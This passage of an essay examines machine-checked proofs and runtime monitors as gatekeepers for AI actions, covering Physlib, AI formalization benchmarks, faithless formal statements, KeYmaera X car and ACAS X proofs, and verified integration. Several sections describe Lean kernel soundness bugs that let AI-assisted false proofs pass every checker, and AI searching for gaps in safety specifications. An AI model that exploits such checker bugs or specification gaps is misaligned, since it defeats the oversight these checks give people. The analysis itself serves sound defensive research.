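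The bug in somebody else's database has a similar remedy. If the owners rebuild the database so that no series of requests can break it, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send the requests. Omohundro wants to rebuild most of the world's infrastructure this way, but he expects this to be difficult and suspects it won't happen until AI has caused disasters. Until an old system is rebuilt or disconnected, the proofs have to describe it as it is, including its bugs.

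Even a new design rests on assumptions that an attacker can try to break. Omohundro gives the example of steel beams. Engineers have good models of how beams bend, but those models fail if someone has tampered with the steel at the mill. He concludes that a formal model should also cover the ways its assumptions can fail. For Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in neighbouring rows of memory, he would like a formal model of the electrical effect and software that provably avoids triggering it. This seems the right approach for a known attack, but it offers less protection against one nobody has thought of, because the deeper model also rests on assumptions.

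Design helps least with things that already exist. Engineers cannot redesign the immune system so that every virus is harmless, or a forest so that no new species can overrun it. Societies are harder still, because a proof would also need a formal account of what people value, and one participant doubted that philosophers would produce one in time. A surgical robot could come with a proof that its blade never leaves a marked region or presses harder than a set force. But the surgeon would still have to rely on clinical evidence to judge whether the patient will recover, because recovery depends on a body that nobody built to a specification.

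## Physics that has been checked by machine, and how well AI does it

Proof assistants contain most of undergraduate mathematics but only scattered parts of physics, though AI is adding to those parts quickly. AI has become very good at proving formal statements written by someone else, but it is less reliable at writing the statements. A proof assistant cannot detect when a statement has lost its physical content, because the statement can still have a valid proof. Proof assistants also have bugs, and in 2026 AI systems helped find several that let Lean accept false theorems.

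### Physlib

Most formal mathematics in Lean builds on Mathlib, which had 289,120 theorems and 137,019 definitions on 24 September 2026. Its closest counterpart in physics, Physlib, is far smaller. It combines PhysLean, a general library that began with particle physics, with Lean-QuantumInfo, which has over a thousand theorems about quantum information. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, Physlib covers basic material in areas such as electromagnetism, along with parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information.

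Physlib has no single set of axioms for all of physics. One contributor can start from Maxwell's equations and another from Ohm's law, and each proves what follows. If somebody later derives Ohm's law from a deeper theory, the results proved from Ohm's law will follow from that theory too. This suits physics, where many links between theories are still missing. Contributors usually write physical assumptions as hypotheses of a theorem, not as new Lean axioms, so if the assumptions contradict one another, only that theorem becomes worthless.

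The drawback is that contributors may describe the same thing in incompatible ways. One might represent an electric field as a smooth function, another as a generalized function that allows for point charges, and another as a geometric object. A theorem about one of these doesn't apply to the others until somebody proves how they correspond.

Physlib also depends on people to review contributions but, unlike Mathlib, has no organization that pays them. A separate part of the project, PhyslibAlpha, accepts contributions after a lighter review, partly to cope with the volume of AI-generated code.

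### Results in fundamental physics

In 2026 Michael Douglas, who later sat on the committee that reviewed the Yang–Mills proof, formalized the free scalar field in four dimensions with three colleagues. In imaginary time this field is random, with a bell-curve distribution. Let φ(f) be the field averaged over space with a smooth weight f. A single formula then determines everything about the field of mass m:

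⟨e^(iφ(f))⟩ = exp(−½ ⟨f, (−Δ + m²)⁻¹ f⟩).

Proving the axioms then means proving properties of this formula. For example, the field is the same in every direction because the operator −Δ + m² is. This method doesn't extend to interacting fields, which have no such formula. The team chose the definitions and the strategy and worked with coding assistants, including Claude Code. They first assumed some mathematical results, which the project later proved or connected to Mathlib.

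Formalization has also helped repair published arguments. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns telling two kinds of quantum source apart, such as one that produces a particular entangled state and one that produces no entanglement. It gives the rate at which the chance of one kind of error falls as one tests more copies. Researchers found a gap in the original proof, and others supplied a corrected one. In 2025 Alex Meiburg, Leonardo Lessa and Rodolfo Soldati checked the corrected proof in Lean and found further small imprecisions.

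In 2026, Joseph Tooby-Smith found an error in a widely cited 2006 paper about a version of the Standard Model with two Higgs fields instead of one. The energy of these fields must have a lower limit, or they could release energy forever. The paper gave a condition meant to guarantee a lower limit, but the condition missed some edge cases.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let K be the square of the field strength. The energy contains terms proportional to K and to K², and the K² terms dominate for strong fields. One might therefore require that the K² terms are never negative and that, in any direction where they vanish, the K terms are not negative either. Now suppose that at a small angle δ from such a direction the energy is

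−δK + ¼δ⁴K².

At δ = 0 the energy is zero, so the test detects no problem. But at K = 2/δ³ the energy is −1/δ², which falls without limit as δ approaches zero. Few physicists would have run into such a case by accident, but an AI searching for a way around a safety specification might look for this kind of gap.

### Results closer to engineering

Engineering models have had less attention. Zhang and Pong (2026), in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory*, formalized one of the simplest useful circuits, a resistor and a capacitor in series. It passes slow signals and blocks fast ones. If R is the resistance, C the capacitance, ω the signal's angular frequency and j the square root of −1, the ratio of output to input voltage is

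H = 1/(1 + jωRC).

They proved in Lean that this follows from the laws for the two components, and that H approaches 1 at low frequencies and 0 at high ones.

Even this circuit was easy to formalize incorrectly. Textbooks give the capacitor's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, as 1/(jωC). For a steady current, ω is zero, so the impedance is infinite and no current flows. But Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so with the textbook formula the capacitor would act like a plain wire, and the output voltage would be 0 when it should equal the input. Lean would still have accepted theorems about this incorrect circuit. Zhang and Pong avoided the problem by treating an open circuit as a separate case.

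Their model leaves out component tolerances and anything connected to the output. They also assume the general theory of systems that respond in proportion to their input, and they don't plan to formalize its advanced results, such as the standard stability tests for feedback loops. Those tests belong to control theory, for which Moritz Doll and Iman Shames published machine-checked foundations in Lean in July 2026. A proof about the thermostat on the chemical tank would need formalized control theory.

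Chemical reactors have a start too. Zhang and Pong cite a 2025 project that formally verified isothermal reactors, which stay at a constant temperature. A proof about the simplest reaction of this kind can be very short. If a substance A turns into B at a rate k, then

A′ = −kA and B′ = kA,

so A + B never changes. The amount of B therefore can't exceed the total at the start, whatever the value of k. In the sealed tank the danger comes from heat, which speeds up the reaction and so produces more heat. A constant-temperature model leaves that out.

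According to *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), there are also formal results in power-flow analysis and on numerical methods for differential equations. Joseph Miller has formalized the mean-field derivation of the Vlasov equation, which describes plasmas. This derivation is one of the links between levels of physics whose error bounds are strong enough to be useful.

Yin and colleagues' survey of formal physics lists nothing on heat transfer, the strength of materials or nuclear reactors. Little electromagnetism has been formalized either. Zhang and Pong gave this as one reason for not building on Physlib, which Pong helps to maintain. Researchers have mostly formalized what interests them, so string theory has had more attention than materials such as steel. Most of the missing engineering models are mathematically simpler than the free scalar field, so the main obstacle to formalizing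 them is labour, which AI is reducing.

### How well AI proves statements about physics

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could prove 200 formal statements from university textbooks and physics competitions, half of them about mechanics. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, with and without a small library of units and physical laws (called PhysLib, but unrelated to Physlib).

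Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5 per cent of the statements with the library and 7.5 per cent without it. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 34.5 per cent with it and 2 per cent without. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the best of the small models trained specifically for proofs, improved only from 11.5 to 14.5 per cent, so the general models gained far more than it did from being shown the relevant laws. But Gemini and Claude proved none of the 34 hardest competition problems, while Kimina-Prover, a small specialist model, proved three.

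We can infer little about current systems from these scores, which were published in October 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since formalized the proof of Navier–Stokes blowup, a far harder task than formalizing a textbook exercise.

AxQM, released on 7 September 2026, is a much larger test. It contains 1,019 statements from *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, the standard textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. Yin and colleagues published no model scores with it, but AI agents did much of the formalization, which is itself evidence of how well AI can formalize physics. The team keeps its complete set of machine-checked proofs private so that future models can't train on them.

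Some of these proofs took more than copying out the book. One exercise is to show that every quantum channel Φ, a process that turns quantum states into other quantum states, leaves at least one state unchanged. The book suggests using a theorem of Juliusz Schauder's that Mathlib lacks. The AxQM proof uses an average instead:

ρₙ = (1/n)(ρ + Φ(ρ) + … + Φⁿ⁻¹(ρ)).

Applying Φ shifts every term by one, so Φ(ρₙ) − ρₙ = (Φⁿ(ρ) − ρ)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The possible states form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these averages converges to a limit, and Φ leaves that limit unchanged.

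AxQM covers only systems that a finite number of complex numbers can describe, such as the bits of a quantum computer. It doesn't cover a particle moving through space. The team formalized 505 of the 687 numbered items it extracted from the book. The rest included essay questions, intuitive arguments and numerical exercises. The project shows that AI with expert supervision can formalize most of a well-organized textbook. It doesn't show how often AI succeeds without that supervision.

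### How well AI writes the statements

*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) tested how well language models could translate 200 university-level problems, mainly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean statements. Lean checked whether each translation compiled, and two other language models judged whether it kept the logical content of the original.

| Model and method | Code compiled | Logic kept, according to GPT-4.1-mini | Logic kept, according to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
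|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, first attempt | 14.5% | 76.5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.1, after seeing its errors | 17% | 82% | 35% |
| Kimina-7B, first attempt | 51.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, as an agent with repeated corrections | 31% | 72.5% | not tested |

Kimina's code compiled most often on the first attempt but rarely had the right content. Training or selecting only for code that compiles could therefore produce statements that have little to do with the original problems. The two judges disagree so widely that neither percentage is a reliable measure of faithfulness, although both ranked GPT-5.1 first. The models date from 2025, so these absolute scores are also out of date.

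The 200 problems also came with formal versions, which a physicist produced in a month using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, for about $50. All of these compiled, but GPT-4.1-mini rated only 72 per cent as keeping the logic of the original. Meadows and colleagues examined what had gone wrong.

One problem concerns a charge q in an electric potential φ that falls to zero far away. The task is to show that bringing the charge from infinity to a distance r changes its energy by qφ(r). On paper, one adds up the work done against the electric field E along the path:

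ΔU = −q ∫ E · dl = q(φ(r) − φ(∞)) = qφ(r).

The Lean version assumes that the energy is q times the potential and that the potential at infinity is zero, which leaves only x − 0 = x to prove. It contains no field, path or integral.

In another case, the formal version replaced a quantum state, which is a vector in a space of many dimensions, with a single complex number z. Lean then confirmed that z times its complex conjugate equals |z|². Similar simplifications appeared in more than three-quarters of the quantum mechanics problems. Meadows and colleagues attribute these to Lean's lack of built-in support for vector calculus and the notation of quantum mechanics. Without that support, a faithful version is harder to write than a simplified one that compiles.

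Some of the changes were improvements. In about a quarter of the problems, the formal version listed assumptions that the original had left out, such as a quantity not being zero. But these additions nearly always came with other kinds of drift.

### Why a checker cannot see the problem

Lean receives only the formal statement and its proof, so it can't check whether the statement matches the textbook problem. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the exercise of proving that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance ½at² in time t. Lean accepts a version that *defines* the distance as ½at² and then proves that it equals ½at², even though this skips the derivation of distance from acceleration. A faithful version defines a path x(t) with x″ = a, x(0) = 0 and x′(0) = 0, and then proves that x(t) = ½at².

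The missing step can also appear among the hypotheses. One example problem from Li and colleagues gives a particle's position as 3t² − 2t and asks for its acceleration and starting velocity. The formal statement assumes the general law x = ½at² + v₀t, so a prover only has to match the coefficients to find a = 6 and v₀ = −2.

Yin and colleagues found a similar flaw in a published test about a quantum algorithm. The test was supposed to require a proof of what the algorithm does to a combination of two states. But it left out the algorithm's circuit and assumed the algorithm's effect on each state, so the result followed from simple addition.

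Another test had "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. The intended claim was that an error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as K/m for some fixed K. In the formal version, for every m there is a K such that f(m) ≤ K/m. K can then depend on m, and choosing K = m·f(m) makes the statement true of any function. A specification for the chemical tank could go wrong in the same way. "There is a pressure that the tank never exceeds" limits the pressure, but "at every moment there is a pressure that the tank does not exceed" is true however high the pressure gets.

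### How people test whether a statement is faithful

The most direct test is for someone who knows both the physics and Lean to compare the definitions with the textbook, as two or more experts did for every problem that Li and colleagues wrote. This becomes difficult when a statement depends on a lot of new code. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

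Reviewers can also prove simple facts that would fail if a definition were wrong. Yin and colleagues give the example of a formal proof that One + One = Two, in which both One and Two stand for zero. The proof is valid, but anyone who then tried to prove that One and Two are different would fail and discover the mistake. The same approach catches a kinetic energy formula that is missing its ½. Newton's laws imply that a force F acting on a particle with velocity v changes its kinetic energy at the rate Fv. With mv² in place of ½mv², the rate comes out as 2Fv, so the proof fails. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend collecting such facts for every definition, including its symmetries and the known special cases it should reproduce. Many physics projects require these facts before accepting a definition.

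Repeated use is further evidence that the definitions are correct. A typical item in AxQM shares 84 per cent of the definitions and lemmas it depends on with at least one other item. The Pauli matrices, which describe basic operations on a quantum bit, each appear in well over a hundred items. A mistake in one of them would probably have made some textbook result impossible to prove. But reuse might not reveal an effect that the whole library had left out, such as the noise in a real quantum computer, because the results could still be consistent with one another.

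AI can help by writing large numbers of these test lemmas. It can also review definitions, but then people have to trust the AI reviewer. The safest arrangement for a gatekeeper is to keep the AI away from the definitions. In the theorem that the tank's AI has to prove, only the action and the sensor readings change from case to case. People could therefore review the world model and the definition of harm once, thoroughly, and the AI would supply only an action and a proof. This doesn't help if only the AI can write the world model.

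### What else has to be trusted

When somebody says that an AI-written proof "is checked in Lean", Buzzard's first question in his post is whether the Lean statement matches the claim. He gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When he looked at OpenAI's October release, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In one paper about a conjecture from 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

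Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gatekeeper that has to decide within seconds would need a strict limit on the length of proofs.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might have been written to deceive. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user supplies a trusted file with the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks the submitted proof against them and can also run a second, independently written checker called nanoda.

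On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that got past all of these safeguards. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Openwall (2026), a security site, reported that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the invalid proof to a bug in how Lean's kernel handled certain self-referring data types, and showed that the bug could be used to prove anything. The developers issued a fix an hour after his report, according to a passage from their account that skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

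The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warn that the bug could be exploited even against comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both. Running two checkers therefore protects less than it seems to if an attacker can study each of them.

Days earlier the developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this bug was less serious because an attacker able to use it already had simpler ways to cheat. In September Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found with the company's internal models. One involved no mathematics. Lean counts a program's references to each object in memory, and pushing that count past its maximum corrupted the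 object.

According to the notes for that release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), these bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for ordinary users checking their own work. The proofs a gatekeeper checks always come from an untrusted source. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

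These bugs give little reason to doubt the mathematics in Mathlib, because its contributors weren't trying to deceive anyone and the developers fixed each bug quickly. But a gatekeeper can't undo an action it allowed before a bug was found. Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof-checking relied on a checker short enough to inspect completely, and Lean's kernel does far more than their 300-line Metamath example. A gatekeeper might do better to translate proofs into a simpler language before checking them, though this would make them longer. It could also require several independent checkers to accept each proof.

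### Davis's analysis and what has changed

The computer scientist Ernest Davis considered machine-checked physics before AI could write such proofs. In *Proof Verification Technology and Elementary Physics* (2018), he argued against what he called the tee-shirt model, the idea that one could take the famous equations of physics, like those printed on T-shirts, as axioms and prove everything else from them.

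His main objection was that equations describe little of how a theory connects to actual objects. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between heavy balls by seeing how far it twisted a wire. Newton's law is only a small part of what one needs to describe the experiment. One also has to know that the wire resists twisting in proportion to the angle, that the rod holding the balls stays straight, and that the balls don't change between being weighed and being used. A mathematician could define a "Cavendish wire" as one that behaves correctly, but would then have to show that the wire in the laboratory is one, which nobody can prove from the wire's atoms.

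Davis also pointed out that physicists constantly use steps that are not deductions. They ignore small effects without calculating them, treat a string as having no thickness, and assume that nothing else will interfere. They may also describe one object in two ways within the same argument. For instance, they might treat a planet as a point when working out its moon's orbit and as a full-sized body when working out the planet's tides.

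To show what formalization would involve, he worked through a textbook problem. A one-kilogram weight hangs on a one-metre string. Someone holds it half a metre to the right of the string's fixed end, at the same height, and lets go. How hard does the string pull when the weight is directly below the fixed end?

The weight first falls straight down for about 87 centimetres while the string is slack. Then the string jerks tight and cancels the part of the velocity along it, instantly removing three-quarters of the weight's kinetic energy. The weight swings down the rest of the way, and at the bottom the string pulls with a force of about 16.7 newtons. Davis needed 23 axioms to state the problem, not counting the underlying mathematics. They included a special rule for the jerk, since a string that can't stretch would otherwise need an infinite force. The last axiom is that gravity and the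 string are the only forces on the weight.

In the talk *Proof Verification Technology and Physics*, Davis (2017) estimated that formalizing college physics would take orders of magnitude more work than formalizing college mathematics.

That work now takes far less labor and time. In 2018 Davis thought that formalizing the classification of finite simple groups would take "truly impossible amounts of expert labor", and by November 2026 Axiom had announced that its AI system had done it. An AI could now write his 23 axioms and solve the problem very quickly.

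Physicists have also become clearer about where deduction should start. Michael Douglas proposes writing the non-rigorous steps of an argument as explicit hypotheses, with a dictionary that links the mathematical symbols to measurable quantities. Yin and colleagues apply this approach to the standard theory of superconductors, which assumes that electrons attract one another slightly and that the forces on each electron can be replaced by an average. Neither assumption has been fully proved, but if both are taken as hypotheses, the material's energy gap and transition temperature follow rigorously. Approximations can be handled similarly, by adding a hypothesis that limits the error.

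This only partly answers Davis's objection about non-deductive steps, because someone must still judge whether each hypothesis is true. In Lean, assuming that a wire resists twisting in proportion to the angle looks the same as assuming what a quantum algorithm does. The first assumption is reasonable because one can measure it, but the second is what the proof was supposed to show.

His last axiom is the hardest to replace. A proof about the chemical tank would need a similar one, perhaps that only the heater, the reaction and the relief valve affect the pressure. AI can list other possible influences, and engineers can add the important ones to the model. But if a worker connects a new pipe to the tank, the proof will still pass every machine check, and only an inspection or a sensor will reveal that the proof no longer applies.

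## Safety proofs for aircraft, vehicles and other machines

Researchers have proved safety properties of cars, trains, robots and advice to pilots without deriving anything from fundamental physics. Their proofs start from a model made up of a few equations of motion and some measured limits, such as the minimum braking a car can reliably deliver. The proofs cover every trajectory the model allows, often for unlimited time. AI can now write some of these proofs. In practice, the proofs are only as reliable as the measured limits, so some systems also check during operation that the machine's behavior still matches the model.

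### Programs that include motion

A controller makes decisions at separate moments, while the machine it controls moves continuously. A language for describing hybrid systems like the chemical tank with its thermostat has to cover both. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents André Platzer's *differential dynamic logic* and KeYmaera X, the proof assistant that implements it. The logic describes a hybrid system as a program in which some commands are differential equations.

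| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := 3 | Sets x to 3 |
| x := * | Sets x to any number whatever |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| {x′ = f & Q} | Lets x change at the rate f for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times |

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every possible run of α. A run may end at any moment during a continuous motion, so P must hold throughout the motion.

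Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their example. Let x be the water level, m the highest safe level and f the flow into the tank (negative if water drains out). The controller adjusts the flow at least every T seconds, where T is positive. The safety theorem is

0 ≤ x ≤ m → [(f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T); t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T})*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m).

The controller may pick any flow that passes the test. Over the next T seconds, the level rises by at most T × (m − x)/T = m − x, so it never exceeds m. The theorem covers every controller that picks only such flows.

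Tests and conditions remove runs from the model. If the tank is empty and the controller tries to drain it, the condition x ≥ 0 stops the motion, and that run goes no further. This is harmless here because a real tank can't hold a negative amount. But a program with no runs satisfies [α]P for every P, and fluid blowup causes this problem for the chemical tank. A second kind of formula, ⟨α⟩P, helps rule it out because it means that at least one run ends with P true.

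### Invariants and the braking car

The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m is an *invariant* of the water tank, meaning that it holds at the start and no permitted motion can break it. If every control cycle preserves the condition, it holds after any number of cycles, so proving it doesn't require predicting the water level.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) used invariants to prove that a vehicle avoids obstacles. Suppose a car travels at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at b = 5 m/s² and accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every T = 0.1 seconds. How far away must the obstacle be for the controller to safely accelerate for one more cycle?

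During that cycle the car covers Tv + AT²/2 = 2.01 metres and reaches v + AT = 20.2 m/s. Braking from a speed w takes w/b seconds at an average speed of w/2, so the car needs another w²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40.8 metres from 20.2 m/s. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) = 40 + 1.4 × 2.01 = 42.8 metres.

The first 40 metres are the braking distance from the present speed, and the other 2.8 allow for one cycle of acceleration.

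The invariant is d > v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle, which means the car always has room to stop. Let s = d − v²/(2b) be the distance to spare. When the car brakes, d and v²/(2b) both fall at the rate v, so s doesn't change. When the car accelerates, s falls by 1 + A/b = 1.4 metres for every metre travelled, which is at most 2.8 metres in one cycle. If the controller accelerates only when s is greater than that, s stays positive, and so does d. KeYmaera X can check this argument with v, b, A and T left as symbols, so one proof covers every car and every speed.

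The car's mass, its engine and the chemistry of its tyres appear nowhere. Apart from the definitions of speed and acceleration, the proof uses only these physical assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², immediately and at every speed | Ice, worn brakes, a delay in the brake system |
| The car never gains speed faster than 2 m/s² | A steep descent, a push from behind |
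| The controller acts at least every 0.1 seconds | Software that hangs |
| The obstacle stays where it is | A pedestrian who walks towards the car |
| The controller knows the speed and the distance exactly | An inaccurate or dirty sensor |
| The controller knows about every obstacle in the path | An obstacle round a bend |
| The car moves forwards along its intended path | A skid |
| Braking brings the car to rest and doesn't reverse it | Rolling back on a hill |

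The first assumption matters most. On ice the brakes might slow the car at only 1 m/s², and it would then need 200 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

Mitsch and colleagues then weakened several of the assumptions. Their proofs cover curved paths, and they allow for inaccurate sensors and imperfect brakes and engines as long as the errors have known limits. For obstacles that move at up to V metres per second, the required distance grows by V times the car's stopping time, including the extra cycle. That time is 4.14 seconds here, so a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s adds 6.2 metres.

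No controller can guarantee that nothing will ever run into the vehicle, so Mitsch and colleagues proved *passive safety*, which means that the vehicle has always stopped before any collision. A passively safe vehicle may still stop where an approaching cyclist can't avoid it, so they also proved a stronger property, which leaves the other party enough room to brake. Choosing between the two properties is part of writing the safety specification, and it means deciding who should bear the blame for a collision, which can't be derived from physics.

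### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with its developers to analyse it in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They specified that no other aircraft may come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically at the same time.

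ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores, which a computer filled by weighing the probability of a near collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table was too large to verify directly, so the team first worked out when each piece of advice is safe, without using the table.

When a pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds, with an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. From then on, the aircraft's lowest possible path is a parabola followed by a straight climb. The advice counts as safe if, at every moment, the intruder is more than 100 feet below that path or more than 500 feet to one side. Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that advice given only under such conditions never leads to a near collision in the model, even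 if the advice changes many times.

This condition refers to all future moments, so it is awkward to test. The team therefore derived a set of inequalities about the present positions and speeds and proved it equivalent to the condition. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returned to this example and used general, proved rules to transfer the safety proof from the first form to the second.

The inequalities made it possible to check the advice at all 648,591,384,375 points of the table. Assuming pilots take three seconds to respond, the advice failed at about 15 billion points, or 2.3 per cent, where some other advice would have passed. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points at which no advice passed, so not all of them were safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 10 billion such points under every set of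 assumptions tried. That paper's check covered only the roughly 196 billion points with no earlier advice in force, and again found about 15 billion failures, or nearly 8 per cent.

In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate. Without intervention, the two would cross altitudes well before they met and be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they did. ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb, the aircraft levels off, and some 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet. The team traced this largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving them. The 2016 paper describes a similar case in which the developers had already found the fault by simulation, so the formal method was not the only way to find such problems.

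Many of the 15 billion failures were less serious than they look, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues also tested whether later advice could still prevent a near collision. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots respond. They had not formally proved that their new model always leaves a safe next piece of advice to give, so this model, too, might run out of permitted runs.

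The theorem is about a model of advice, and it would be wrong to say that anyone has proved ACAS X itself safe. The model assumes that:

- both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and the intruder never changes its rate of climb;
- there is only one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system of its own;
- the pilot follows the advice, within the stated delay and with the stated acceleration;
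- the sensors are perfect.

The comparison also left out corrections that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight, such as those it makes when the ground is near. It checked only the points stored in the table, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later addressed the restrictions on the intruder by treating the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

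Some proofs assume that pilots follow the advice of TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. That assumption failed in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Proofs that rely on it do not cover that accident.

### Checking the model during operation

If a machine departs from its model, then in the words of Mitsch and Platzer, "all bets are off". Their method, ModelPlex, turns the model into a runtime monitor, a program that checks whether the proof still applies. For the water tank, one monitor examines each decision before the valves move. If f⁺ is the flow that the controller has chosen, the monitor checks that

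−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/T.

Another monitor compares successive measurements. If the flow was f for t seconds, the level should have changed from x to x + ft, and t should be at most T. If either check fails, a simple fallback, such as draining the tank, takes over. KeYmaera X derives the monitors from the model and proves that the model allows any step that passes.

In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, the controller chose too large an inflow, and the first monitor rejected it. Later, water entered slightly faster than the controller had commanded. Only the second monitor could detect this, because the command was correct. A monitor of this kind could also reveal the new pipe that a worker connects to the chemical tank, if the pipe changes the pressure by more than the model allows.

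A monitor detects a deviation from the model only after it has happened, so the fallback needs a margin. If the true flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to δ, it is enough to require f ≤ (m − x)/T − δ. Without some limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model, no monitor can guarantee safety. A monitor also can't help when the fallback depends on the assumption that has failed. In a car braking on ice, it would detect within a fraction of a second that the car was slowing by 1 m/s² instead of 5, but the car would still need 200 metres to stop.

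Monitors take little computation to run. The one that checks a ground robot's decisions contains 108 arithmetic and logical operations, although the proof behind it took 3,350 steps. A gatekeeper built this way would need only one general proof, prepared in advance, and could then check each action by evaluating a formula. This avoids checking a long proof within seconds, but it works only for kinds of action that somebody has already modelled.

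The monitor must also stay correct when it is translated into a program that a computer can run, with rounded numbers in place of exact ones. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, proved this translation correct using three proof assistants and tested the result on a robot. Their remaining physical assumption is that the environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (October 2026) applied a similar combination of verification and monitoring to part of Autoware, software for self-driving vehicles.

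### Verified integration and the Lorenz attractor

When an equation has no convenient invariant and no exact formula for its solution, a computer can still enclose the solution between proven limits. For example, suppose x′ = −x, x starts at 1, and the time step is 0.1. The computer first tries a range of 0.8 to 1 for x during the step. In that range, the rate of change lies between −1 and −0.8, so x can fall by at most 0.1 and can't rise. It therefore stays between 0.9 and 1, which confirms the trial range. With this narrower range, the rate lies between −1 and −0.9, so x ends the step between 0.90 and 0.91. The true value is about 0.905.

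Software repeats this for many steps and many variables. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding can't exclude the true value. The resulting set contains the reachable set, so if it avoids the harmful region, the machine does too.

The best-known use of this method concerns three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

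x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

Computer plots show the solutions circling two centres in an endless, irregular pattern called the *Lorenz attractor*. An ordinary simulation couldn't prove that the pattern was real, because the equations are chaotic and an error in the sixteenth digit grows to the size of the whole pattern in about 40 units of time.

Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that the Lorenz equations have a chaotic attractor. He placed a plane across the flow and covered part of it with small rectangles. His program enclosed all the solutions starting in each rectangle until they next crossed the plane, and showed that they landed back inside the covered region, which is therefore an invariant. The program also bounded how much the flow stretches the distance between neighbouring solutions, which established the chaos.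 Each calculation ran only from one crossing to the next, so the errors didn't have time to grow out of control. A safety proof could use the same approach to show that a chaotic machine stays within limits forever, even though nobody can predict its exact state for long.

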